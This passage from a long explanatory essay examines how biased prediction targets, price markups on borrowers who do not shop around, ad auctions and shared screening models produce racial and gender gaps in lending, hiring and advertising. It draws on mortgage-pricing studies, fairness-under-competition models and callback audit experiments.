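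Later research on detecting racial bias in health data tested a way to find such errors with less data by comparing possible targets, such as total costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The method identified the least biased target using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the same case to examine which risk factors such software should include. Adding inputs does not always help when the target is biased. For example, the number of past appointments may predict spending partly because it reflects access to care, so including it could improve the prediction of spending but make the ranking by need worse.

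Whether a competing software company would correct the error depends on what its customers want. A health system that wants to cut spending already has the prediction it needs. A system that wants to treat the sickest patients has a reason to switch, but it will notice the problem only if it compares the rankings with patients' health instead of their bills.

### Telling a mistake from a dislike

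Mistaken and prejudiced employers are as hard to tell apart as the lenders in the earlier loan example. Suppose three employers use a hiring test with a reliability of 0.5. All three believe that group A's average skill is 70 and require a predicted skill of 75 from its members, so group A applicants need a score of 80.

| Employer | Believed average skill in group B | Predicted skill required of group B | Score group B needs |
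|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Prejudiced | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Somewhat mistaken and somewhat prejudiced | 65 | 77.5 | 90 |

Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for all the combinations of beliefs and tastes that lead to the same decisions. A researcher who sends matched applications to employers on the same curve can discover that they treat group B worse, but not which combination of beliefs and tastes is the reason.

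Data on workers' performance do not reliably show which employers are prejudiced. If group B's true average is 70, its members who score 90 have an average skill of 80, while group A members who score 80 have an average skill of 75. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were correct would conclude that all three were prejudiced, which is wrong about the first and overstates the prejudice of the third. If group B's true average is 60, its members who score 90 have an average skill of 75, the same as group A members who just meet their cut-off. The researcher would then conclude that none of the three employers was prejudiced, although two are.

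To separate the causes, researchers can ask employers what they believe or give them correct information, as Bohren and colleagues did in an experiment. They can also give employers more test scores. Averaging nine independent scores instead of using one raises reliability to 0.9. The mistaken employer's cut-off is then only 1.1 points higher for group B than for group A, because the employer now relies more on individual results than on the belief about the group. The prejudiced employer's cut-off is still 5.6 points higher.

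Prediction errors are easier to examine in a profit-optimized model, because its owner can store every prediction and compare it with what happened. This comparison can show that a lender's model misjudges risk by group, and one US online lender's records contain an example. But the comparison covers only people who received loans, so mistakes about applicants the model rejects can remain hidden.

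### When a rival should correct the error

Competition should correct an error if firms can see outcomes that contradict it, the error is large, and the firm that discovers it can keep enough of the resulting profit. The uncapped loan market meets these conditions fairly well, since every lender sees repayments and any lender that notices the error can profitably undercut the 14.44% rate. Software that retrains on recent repayments might find the error even if no one is looking for it.

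A lender keeps the gain from a discovery for longer if rivals cannot see its records or its customers are slow to switch. Both conditions also weaken competition. If rivals can copy the discovery immediately, borrowers soon benefit, but no lender has much reason to pay for the search. A public body could pay for trial loans and publish the results, since it does not need to recover the cost from borrowers.

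Small errors are much harder to find. When the true default rate is 5%, a lender needs about 76 loans to measure it to within 5 percentage points, and about 7,600 to measure it to within half a point. A small group may never take out that many loans from one lender. Correcting a small error is also less profitable. If every lender believed the rate was 5.5%, group B would pay 8.99% interest instead of 8.42%, and lenders would earn about $0.55 more per $100 lent than they expected. A rival that corrected this error could make about a tenth as much profit per loan as one that corrected a 5-point error.

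## Unequal prices and advertising that do not come from risk

In the earlier example, the most profitable offer to a borrower with a break-even rate of 8.42% was 18.42%, because she had seen no other offer. A lender that can tell borrowers who see only one offer from those who ask for several quotes can charge the two groups different rates.

### Pricing by who will leave

Let m be the markup, the number of percentage points a lender adds to the break-even rate, and let A(m) be the share of borrowers who accept the offer. Each $100 lent earns (1 − p)m dollars, so the expected profit on each $100 offered is (1 − p) × m × A(m). A higher markup earns more from everyone who still accepts and loses the whole margin on those who leave. Profit peaks where these two effects cancel out, at

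m = A(m) / −A′(m)

where −A′(m) is the share of borrowers who leave for each extra point. If few leave, the best markup is high. The default probability p drops out, because it changes the break-even rate but not the best markup.

A model can learn A(m) from records of which offers people accepted. Suppose every borrower has a 5% chance of default, so the break-even rate is 8.42% for all of them, and the lender has varied its past offers at random. Each extra percentage point of markup drove away 50 in 100 applicants who came from a price-comparison website, but only 10 in 100 who came on an estate agent's recommendation. The most profitable markup is then 1 point for website applicants and 5 points for recommended ones, so the model offers them 9.42% and 13.42%. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B come from the website, group A's average rate is 10.62% and group B's is 11.82%, even though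 the groups are equally risky and the model has no data on group membership.

This is a form of accurate statistical discrimination in which the lender predicts who will shop around instead of who will default. No rival can profitably undercut a rate that reflects real risk, but a rival that offered the recommended applicants 10% would earn $1.50 per $100. More competition should therefore narrow price gaps based on who shops around, as long as the better offers reach people who do not look for them.

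### Mortgages that leave the lender no default risk

To find such markups in real prices, a researcher has to rule out risk as the explanation. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) does this with mortgages that US lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bundle mortgages into securities and guarantee investors against default. In return, they charge a fee set by a grid of 72 cells, based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

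Once a lender has sold a loan, a default costs it almost nothing, so the fee is its whole cost of credit risk, even if the grid predicts default badly. A borrower's wealth or job security may affect whether she repays, but it gives the lender no reason to charge her more than someone else in the same cell. If two borrowers in the same cell take out loans in the same month at different rates, the difference comes from the lender's own pricing.

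A few costs could still vary with risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can make a lender buy back a loan with false or missing documents, though this became rare after 2008. Large banks often keep collecting payments on loans they have sold, and late payers cost them more. Excluding the 25 largest lenders each year changed the results little.

The sample contained about 3.6 million thirty-year, fixed-rate loans made between 2009 and 2015. On loans to buy a home, black and Latino borrowers paid 9.0 basis points more than other borrowers (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The fee grid and the month of the loan accounted for 1.1 basis points of this gap, leaving 7.9 basis points, or about $185 a year on a loan of average size. On loans that replaced an existing mortgage, the gap was 3.6 basis points.

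Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charge more where competition is weak or borrowers shop around less. The smaller gap on refinancing fits this idea, since those borrowers have been through the process before and are not hurrying to buy a house. Among customers of the same lender in the same county, the gap on purchase loans fell to 5.2 basis points, so about a third of the full gap came from differences between lenders and places. But the study had no data on how many quotes borrowers obtained, so their shopping behaviour is an inference.

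They also examined rejections. A lender that turns away a borrower whom Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would accept loses an almost riskless profit, so Becker's argument applies. Across all lenders, black and Latino applicants were 9.6 percentage points more likely to be turned down for a purchase loan than similar applicants. Fintech lenders, which process applications mainly by algorithm, had no such gap, though they still charged these borrowers more. A firm that cares only about profit would also accept every profitable customer and charge more to those who will pay it. The evidence on rejections is weaker than that on prices, because the researchers had to use neighbourhood figures in place of each applicant's credit score and debts.

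### What the published version changed

In their 2019 paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra interest at $765 million a year and found that the gap was 40% smaller at fintech lenders. They calculated the annual cost by applying their two gaps to all $9.5 trillion of US mortgage debt, although they had studied only loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Both results changed in the published version. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimates the cost at over $450 million a year and finds that fintech lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that mostly serves buyers with little wealth. These were loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and refinancing loans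 from 2018 and 2019.

The claim that algorithms cut price discrimination by 40% therefore no longer holds for the loans on which it was first made. The published finding is closer to that of an October 2018 draft, in which Bartlett and colleagues reported gaps of 6 to 9 basis points at both kinds of lender. In every version, black and Latino borrowers paid more at the same credit risk. The published version also reports that the gap was largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

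### Higher rates in exchange for lower fees

A US mortgage has two prices, the interest rate and an upfront charge. Borrowers can pay "points", each 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate in return for a credit towards their closing costs. A borrower who is short of cash may prefer the credit, and a researcher who sees only her interest rate could mistake her higher rate for discrimination.

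Bartlett and colleagues had no data on points, so in 2019 they tried to allow for them by looking at borrowers who were unlikely to pay points or take credits. They found gaps at least as large. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, observed points directly, using FHA loans for home purchases in 2014 and 2015. Lenders also bear little or no default risk on these loans, because the FHA insures them.

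Before any adjustment, black borrowers paid interest rates about 8 basis points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers about 10. Among customers of the same lender with similar credit scores and incomes, the gaps shrank to between 1.5 and 3 basis points. The black borrowers also paid about 0.08 fewer points, which saved them $160 upfront on a $200,000 loan. Bhutta and Hizmo found that lenders offered each group virtually identical schedules of rates and points, but black and Hispanic borrowers had ended up further towards the high-rate, low-fee end.

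Even with identical schedules, lenders earned about $130 more on a typical loan to a black borrower than on one to a white borrower, because investors pay lenders more for a loan with a higher rate and lenders pass on only part of the difference as a credit. Loan officers may also have steered minority customers towards the high-rate options. Bhutta and Hizmo cannot rule this out, but they think differences in borrowers' cash or preferences are a more likely explanation, partly because Asian borrowers had the lowest rates and paid the most points.

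Comparing customers of the same lender also leaves out the higher prices some people pay because they did not shop around and went to an expensive lender. When Bhutta and Hizmo included comparisons between customers of different lenders, the difference in lenders' revenue grew.

Controlling for points does not fully solve the problem either. Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, point out that minority borrowers can pay the same fees as white borrowers with the same rate, yet a higher rate than white borrowers with the same fees. The same loans can therefore suggest equal treatment or discrimination, depending on the comparison. Zhang and Willen instead used cases where one loan has both a lower rate and lower fees than another, since any borrower would prefer it. They then calculated the smallest difference in the offers to each group that could explain the loans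 people chose.

Using loans from 2018 and 2019, they detected no difference on FHA mortgages, which supports Bhutta and Hizmo. On conforming mortgages, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher to get the choices offered to similar white borrowers at the same lender. Hispanic borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.5 basis points higher.

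The trade-off between rates and fees therefore explains the interest-rate gaps on FHA loans, but not all of the gap on the loans that Bartlett and colleagues first studied. The 1.7 basis points are a minimum. The closest comparable figure in the 2019 paper, for customers of the same lender in the same county, is 5.2 basis points. The two estimates cover different years, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of points. On conventional loans, which the government does not insure, fees may add to the gap. National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* reports that black and Hispanic borrowers paid roughly six basis points more in interest than white borrowers on conventional purchase loans, and also paid more in total loan costs.

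### Whether more lenders would help

If lenders add markups for people who don't shop around, the number of lenders nearby may matter less than the number of quotes each borrower gets. Bhutta and Hizmo found that rates on FHA loans with the same points and the highest permitted loan-to-value ratio differed by 45 basis points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, after adjusting for credit score, place and date. If lenders' offers were spread evenly with the same 45-point gap, they would span about 56 basis points. A borrower who took a single quote would then pay, on average, 28 basis points more than the cheapest offer, and one who took the better of two quotes would pay 19 basis points more than the cheapest.

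A second quote would thus be worth about 9 basis points, more than the whole gap of 7.9 in the 2019 paper. But if 60% of white borrowers and 40% of black borrowers got one, the groups would differ by only about 2 basis points. The number of quotes alone could produce the whole gap only if almost every white borrower and almost no black borrower got a second one. Otherwise, the rest of the gap would have to come from points, from a wider spread of rates than FHA loans had, or from lenders that quote higher prices to people they expect not to shop around.

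Mortgage borrowers have many lenders to choose from. Brunetti, Harris and Spyridopoulos (2026), in *Does Banking Consolidation Harm Households?*, count more than 130 active lenders in a typical US county, with a median market share of 0.4%. They followed 44 million mortgages around nearly 5,000 bank mergers and found no change in interest rates, approvals or late payments. Regulators had reviewed these mergers, so more harmful ones may never have gone ahead. The study also does not compare racial groups. Its results suggest that losing one lender out of a hundred makes little difference, but they are not evidence that borrowers shop around.

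Weaker competition seems to raise other parts of the price. Equitable Growth's *Do Mortgage Lenders Compete Locally?* (2021) describes work by Jørring and Buchak, who found that concentration in a local market raised upfront fees but did not change interest rates. Ratnadiwakara and Yerramilli found that banks that bought rivals raised their rates on risky loans, but only on those they could not sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. In Canada, where borrowers negotiate their rates, *The Effect of Mergers in Search Market* (Allen, Clark and Houde, 2013) studied a merger that left borrowers with one fewer lender to bargain with. These findings are consistent with the link between competition and racial gaps in US car loans.

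Changes over time are harder to interpret. Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2019 that the gap had narrowed between 2009 and 2015, and suggested that online applications might have made it easier to compare lenders. A longer series from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, compares similar borrowers in mostly black and Hispanic neighbourhoods with those in mostly white ones.

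| Period | Gap on purchase loans (basis points) | Gap on refinancing (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, the peak | 19 | 23 |
| 2010–2021, average | 8 | 7 |
| 2022 | 3 | 4 |
| 2023 | −3 | −2 |

The gap was fairly stable from 2010 to 2021 even as online lending spread, so easier comparison does not seem to have been enough to remove it. The gap then fell quickly when mortgage rates rose from 3.4% to 7.4% and refinancing collapsed. FHFA suggests that lenders competing for fewer customers may have found unequal pricing more costly. Borrowers may also have become more sensitive to price, and regulators were enforcing fair-lending law more actively. FHFA did not test these explanations. Its data omit points, so some borrowers may have gotten lower rates by paying higher fees.

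### When rivals bid up the price of reaching a group

In online advertising, competition can leave a group worse served because other firms want its attention more. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, and the gap was largest among people aged 25 to 54.

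Lambrecht and Tucker checked whether the software had learned that women were not interested. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men, at 0.167% against 0.131%. Women did not use Facebook less, and the gap was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school. The remaining explanation was price. Facebook typically holds an auction each time a user loads a page, and the winner depends on the bids and on how likely the user is to respond. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men.

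A simplified auction shows how this produces the gap. Suppose the careers website bids 20 cents for anyone, the highest rival bid is evenly spread between 0 and 40 cents for men and between 0 and 50 cents for women, and the winner pays the highest rival bid. The website wins half of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, so it reaches 25% more men than women. It pays an average of 10 cents for men and women alike, because it wins only when the highest rival bid is below 20 cents. The real campaign also paid almost the same for a click from a man as from a woman, about 12 cents, so the advertiser would not have noticed the problem from its bills.

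Women attract higher bids because advertisers of household goods expect them to buy more. Data from an online retailer supported this, since women who clicked on one of its advertisements were more likely to buy than men who did. If another such retailer entered the auction and bid more for women, the careers website would reach even fewer of them.

Becker's argument relies on the disfavoured group being cheaper to hire. Here the under-served group, women, costs more to reach, so an advertiser that wants the most views for its money will reach fewer of them even if it has no preference between the sexes.

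Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the campaign in the United States on three other platforms.

| Platform | Views by men | Views by women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available |

Men saw the advertisement more often on all three platforms, so an advertiser could not have avoided the gap by switching between them. On Instagram, lower interest among women may explain part of the difference. Lambrecht and Tucker tested only one careers advertisement and could not see how any platform's software selected viewers. They inferred competing bids from Facebook's suggestions instead of observing them, and they describe the evidence for the price explanation as suggestive.

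An advertiser could in principle correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns and bidding more for women. In the simplified auction, a bid of 25 cents would win half the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried running separate campaigns, but Facebook, citing federal discrimination law, rejected the advertisements because it does not let employment advertisers exclude either sex. Retailers face no such restriction and can keep bidding more for women. Publishing the software's code would not have helped much either, since it would probably have shown only an instruction to keep the advertiser's costs low.

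## Several competing firms using fair or similar models

The careers advertisement on Facebook reached fewer women than men, although its buyer treated both sexes the same. Markets for loans and jobs can also produce unequal results even when every firm passes a fairness test. These tests usually examine each firm's decisions separately, but an applicant mainly needs any one firm to accept her.

In an example from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), a college gives each member of group A a 75% chance of admission. In group B, it admits half the members for certain and gives the other half a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of group A and 87.5% of group B get at least one place. A second application helps group B less because its members who are rejected by one college have only a 50% chance at the other.

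### Two fair lenders

Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, study lenders that satisfy equal opportunity, meaning that each lender accepts the same share of good borrowers, those who would repay, in both groups. The fairness of the market depends on the share of each group's good borrowers who get at least one offer.

A good borrower goes without a loan only if both lenders reject her. Let β₁ and β₂ be the shares of good borrowers that the lenders wrongly reject, and let ρ be the correlation between their decisions about good borrowers in her group. Then

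P(both reject) = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

where σ = √(β(1 − β)) is the standard deviation of a lender's errors. Equal opportunity makes β and σ the same for both groups, so only ρ can differ, and the gap in the share with an offer is

gap = σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

In the main example, two lenders each have plenty of data on group A and build their own models. Neither has enough data on group B, so both buy the same model for that group from an outside firm. If every model wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers, and the errors for group A are independent, only 4% of good borrowers in group A are rejected by both lenders and 96% get an offer. The lenders always agree about group B, so only 80% of its good borrowers get an offer. The gap is 16 points, which matches σ₁σ₂ = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An inspector who examined only one lender would miss it, because each lender accepts 80% of good borrowers in both groups.

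Adding lenders widens the gap if they all buy the same model for group B. With five lenders, 99.97% of group A's good borrowers get an offer, while group B's share stays at 80%. More accurate models narrow the gap. If each of two lenders wrongly rejected only 5% of good borrowers, the gap would be 4.75 points.

A gap can also arise without a shared model, because lenders serve different people. Suppose the two lenders' errors are independent and everyone in group A can apply to both, but half of group B can apply to only one. Good borrowers get an offer 96% of the time if they can apply to both lenders and 80% of the time if they can apply to only one. Overall, 96% of good borrowers in group A get an offer, compared with 88% in group B. An equal opportunity test doesn't detect this gap because it covers only a lender's own applicants.

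### Fairness adjustments that widen the gap

A lender can meet equal opportunity by changing some of its model's decisions at random until it accepts good borrowers from each group at the same rate. Gradwohl and colleagues show that this can make the market less equal. In one example, two lenders use the same model for group B, and it wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers. For group A, each lender uses its own model, which wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.375. Each lender therefore rejects more of group A's good borrowers, but only 10% of them are rejected by both lenders (0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16). Before either lender changes its decisions, 90% of good borrowers in each group get at least one offer.

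Each lender then approves a random half of the group A applicants it had rejected, which cuts its wrongful rejections in that group to 10%. A good borrower whom both lenders had rejected now goes without a loan only if both reject her again, so 97.5% of group A's good borrowers get an offer, while group B's share remains 90%. The gap grows because more of group A gets offers, and nobody in group B loses a loan.

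In another of their examples, equalizing error rates does harm someone. One lender serves both groups, makes no mistakes about group A and wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers in group B. Its rival serves only group B and makes no mistakes, so every good borrower has an offer. If the first lender equalizes its error rates by also rejecting 20% of good borrowers in group A, those borrowers lose their only offer, and group B gains nothing.

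To see how often adjustments widen the gap, Gradwohl and colleagues trained simple models on records of about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, between 2007 and 2015. The public data do not include race or sex, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. They ran each experiment 500 times per training set size. The table gives the approximate share of runs in which the adjustment widened the market gap.

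| The two lenders' models | 300 training loans | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and decision tree, same data | 79% | 54% | 30% |
| Two logistic regressions, one trained on short loans and one on long loans | 79% | 40% | 16% |
| Logistic regression and decision tree, one trained on short loans and one on long loans | 78% | 40% | 17% |
| Two logistic regressions, one lender serving only people with mortgages | 56% | 8% | 0% |

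These figures count how often the gap grew, not by how much. In one reported run, the adjustment cut the lenders' own gaps from 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points to 0.4 and 1.0, while the market gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 points, far less than the 16 points in the worked example. The experiments show that the effect can occur with real loan data, but not that it is large or that it affects racial groups.

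### What the extra offers cost

Lenders in this model do not set interest rates. If they did, the group with more offers might pay higher rates, because many of the people one lender rejects will default. For example, each group might have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. Each model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, and lenders pay 3% for funds.

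| | Group A (independent models) | Group B (shared model) |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers with an offer | 768 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Defaulters with an offer | 72 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Break-even rate | 12.7% | 9.4% |

Group A's good borrowers are more likely to get a loan, but they pay about three points more for it.

By the same arithmetic, a rival might not lend to the 160 good borrowers in group B whom the shared model rejects, because the model also rejects 160 defaulters. An entrant with its own equally accurate model would approve 128 of the good borrowers and 32 of the defaulters, and would need to charge 28.75% to break even. To break even at 14.44%, it could approve only about 14 of the defaulters. The shared error therefore survives unless a rival has a considerably better model for these applicants.

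The model also assumes that borrowers want only one offer. In an appendix, Gradwohl and colleagues let them value a second one. In the 16-point example, 64% of group A's good borrowers get two offers and 32% get one, while 80% of group B's get two. Group A is better off if a second offer is worth less than the first, and group B is if it is worth more. If the two offers are worth the same, there is no gap. A second offer could be very valuable where lenders charge more to people who have only one.

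### Why rivals choose the same model

Competition may lead firms to share a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. When the algorithm is sufficiently accurate, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had made their own rankings, because the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up on the shared list, when by ranking the candidates itself it might have found a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

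The loss can be small, about 4% of the total quality of the hires in one example with three candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Firms can also avoid much of the loss by taking into account that their rivals see the same scores, according to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

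All these results concern the average quality of the people hired, which could hold up well even if every firm rejects the same applicants. Sharing can also keep firms from noticing which applicants they underrate. In simulations from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), firms that began with one shared set of information about candidates misjudged more of them than firms that began with separate information. A shared model that pooled all the separate information misjudged about as few candidates as the separate models did, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms could easily build one.

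### Applicants whom everyone rejects

The best measurement of repeated rejection comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics builds a model for each position by comparing the game results of current employees with those of random people in its database. Employers are unlikely to consider anyone the model does not recommend.

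Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, that share would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the share expected by chance given each position's own rejection rate, and the actual share was higher for every number of applications. Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. But pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can count against them in many applications.

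Some of the excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since employers will often reject a person who suits few jobs, even if they judge her separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that repeated rejection in that experiment was as common as chance would predict. However, Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so the comparison cannot show how often unconnected employers would reject the same real person.

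Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But in simulations where applicants applied only to a limited range of related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, so the overall figures pass. But 10.6% of positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Most applicants did not state their race. In the lending example, the market fails even though each firm passes, so checking only single firms or positions,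 or only the combined figures, can miss a problem.

Firms that use different suppliers may still make correlated decisions. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of the agreement between rankings may have been justified, because the firms all used the same job description.

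Lenders with separate models often rely on similar credit scores. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that the amount and price of a US consumer loan depend mostly on the borrower's credit score, usually from FICO or VantageScore. These scores are less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers, so lenders that know little else about these borrowers may make more strongly correlated mistakes about them than about others.

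Gies College of Business (2025), at the University of Illinois, describes a study of US mortgages from 2018 to 2023 that compared racial gaps at large banks, small banks, credit unions, fintech lenders and other non-bank lenders. No type of lender eliminated the disadvantage for minority borrowers. But we cannot tell from these gaps how many of the people one lender rejected got a loan from another.

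### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared model doesn't necessarily exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose favourite has taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. They also doubt that separate decision-makers make independent errors, since human recruiters share many prejudices, such as underrating people with foreign accents. In the lending example, raising the correlation for group A from zero to 0.5 would halve the gap to 8 points.

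However, a gap between groups can still arise when the number of places is fixed. In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) study colleges that adjust their cut-offs to fill a limited number of places. They show that members of a group are more likely to get no place when the colleges' scores for that group are more strongly correlated, even if every group is fairly represented at every level of each college's ranking.

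For example, suppose two colleges together have places for 60% of applicants, and the two applicant groups are equally large and have the same distribution of scores at each college. If the colleges use one shared score for every applicant, or score every applicant independently, 60% of each group gets a place. But if they share scores for group B and score group A independently, each college admits applicants who score above roughly the 52nd percentile, and 72% of group A but only 48% of group B gets a place. Sharing scores for only one group causes the gap, while the fixed number of places keeps the total admitted at 60%.

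Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to credit by assuming that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This assumption fits less well for a lender that approves everyone above a break-even cut-off and sells its mortgages to Fannie Mae. Such a lender can keep lending as long as good applicants appear, so it does not have to replace a rejected borrower with someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when firms use fixed cut-offs, separate models will accept more people than a shared one. In such a market, a shared mistake can reduce the number of good borrowers who get a loan as well as change which group they come from.

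## What experiments with matched applications show

Wage records and loan files don't include everything the employer or lender saw, so two applicants who look alike in the data may have looked different to the person who chose between them. An audit study avoids this problem because the researchers write the applications themselves. In the most common version, the correspondence experiment, they send fictitious résumés to real vacancies and assign the names at random, so the same résumé sometimes carries a name common in one group and sometimes a name common in another. Any systematic difference in replies must therefore come from the names.

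Earlier researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews instead of sending matched applications. Critics pointed out that no two actors are identical in everything an employer might notice, and that the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Actors are also expensive, so studies could use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

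### Callback rates under different names

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they gave one résumé a name common among black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a street survey did not link with the expected race.

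"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés. Employers replied to 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names, so an applicant had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one reply with a white-sounding name and about 15 with a black-sounding name. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name raised it by about as much as eight more years of experience.

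*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 US experiments covering 55,842 applications. In experiments since 1989, white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap narrowed modestly for Latinos but did not change over 25 years for black applicants.

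If competition were steadily removing employers who pass over good black applicants, the callback gap should have shrunk. But Becker argued that prejudiced firms can survive as long as enough other firms hire the people they reject, and callback experiments do not measure whether enough firms do so.

In the largest US experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, eight to each vacancy. The table compares it with Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and the first stage of a later one, *Do black lives matter to employers?*, which used applicants with a background in policing, firefighting or code enforcement.

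| Experiment | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, black names | Gap in points | Extra callbacks for white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 50% |
| *Do black lives matter to employers?*, Boston and Philadelphia, before George Floyd's killing in 2020 | 24.5% | 17.9% | 6.6 | 37% |
| Kline and colleagues, 108 large companies | about 25% | about 23% | 2.1 | 9% |

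Kline and colleagues suggest that their proportional gap is smaller because very large employers may be less biased, and because their applicants got many more replies overall.

### How much of the gap comes from a few firms

Kline and colleagues applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, so they could estimate the callback gap at each separately. The most discriminating fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that black applicants lost. If the share is half, the gap averages about 5.3 percentage points in that fifth and 1.3 points in the rest. A black applicant who knew which companies to avoid could reduce the gap by more than a third, but not eliminate it. The data were consistent with all 108 companies favouring white names at least slightly.

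In Becker's model, black workers know which employers discriminate most and avoid them, but real applicants see only their own rejections. Kline and colleagues needed up to 1,000 applications per company to measure the callback gaps, and even then they could confidently identify only 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost callbacks. The researchers named the employers only in a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), which graded 97 of them.

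Rivals may also gain little from hiring the applicants an employer rejects. An employer with dozens of suitable applicants for an entry-level job loses almost nothing by turning away one of two equally good ones. Reynolds made this argument about firms that pay above the market wage. A competitor that also has plenty of applicants and pays everyone the same gains just as little by hiring the rejected applicant.

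Racial gaps in callbacks were smaller at more profitable companies, which fits Becker's claim that prejudice costs employers money. They were also much smaller at companies that handled callbacks centrally, so better management could explain both the higher profits and the fairer treatment. Poor management could likewise explain Pager's finding that discriminating employers in New York were more likely to close.

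Men and women received callbacks at about the same rate overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

### What employers do when they lose information

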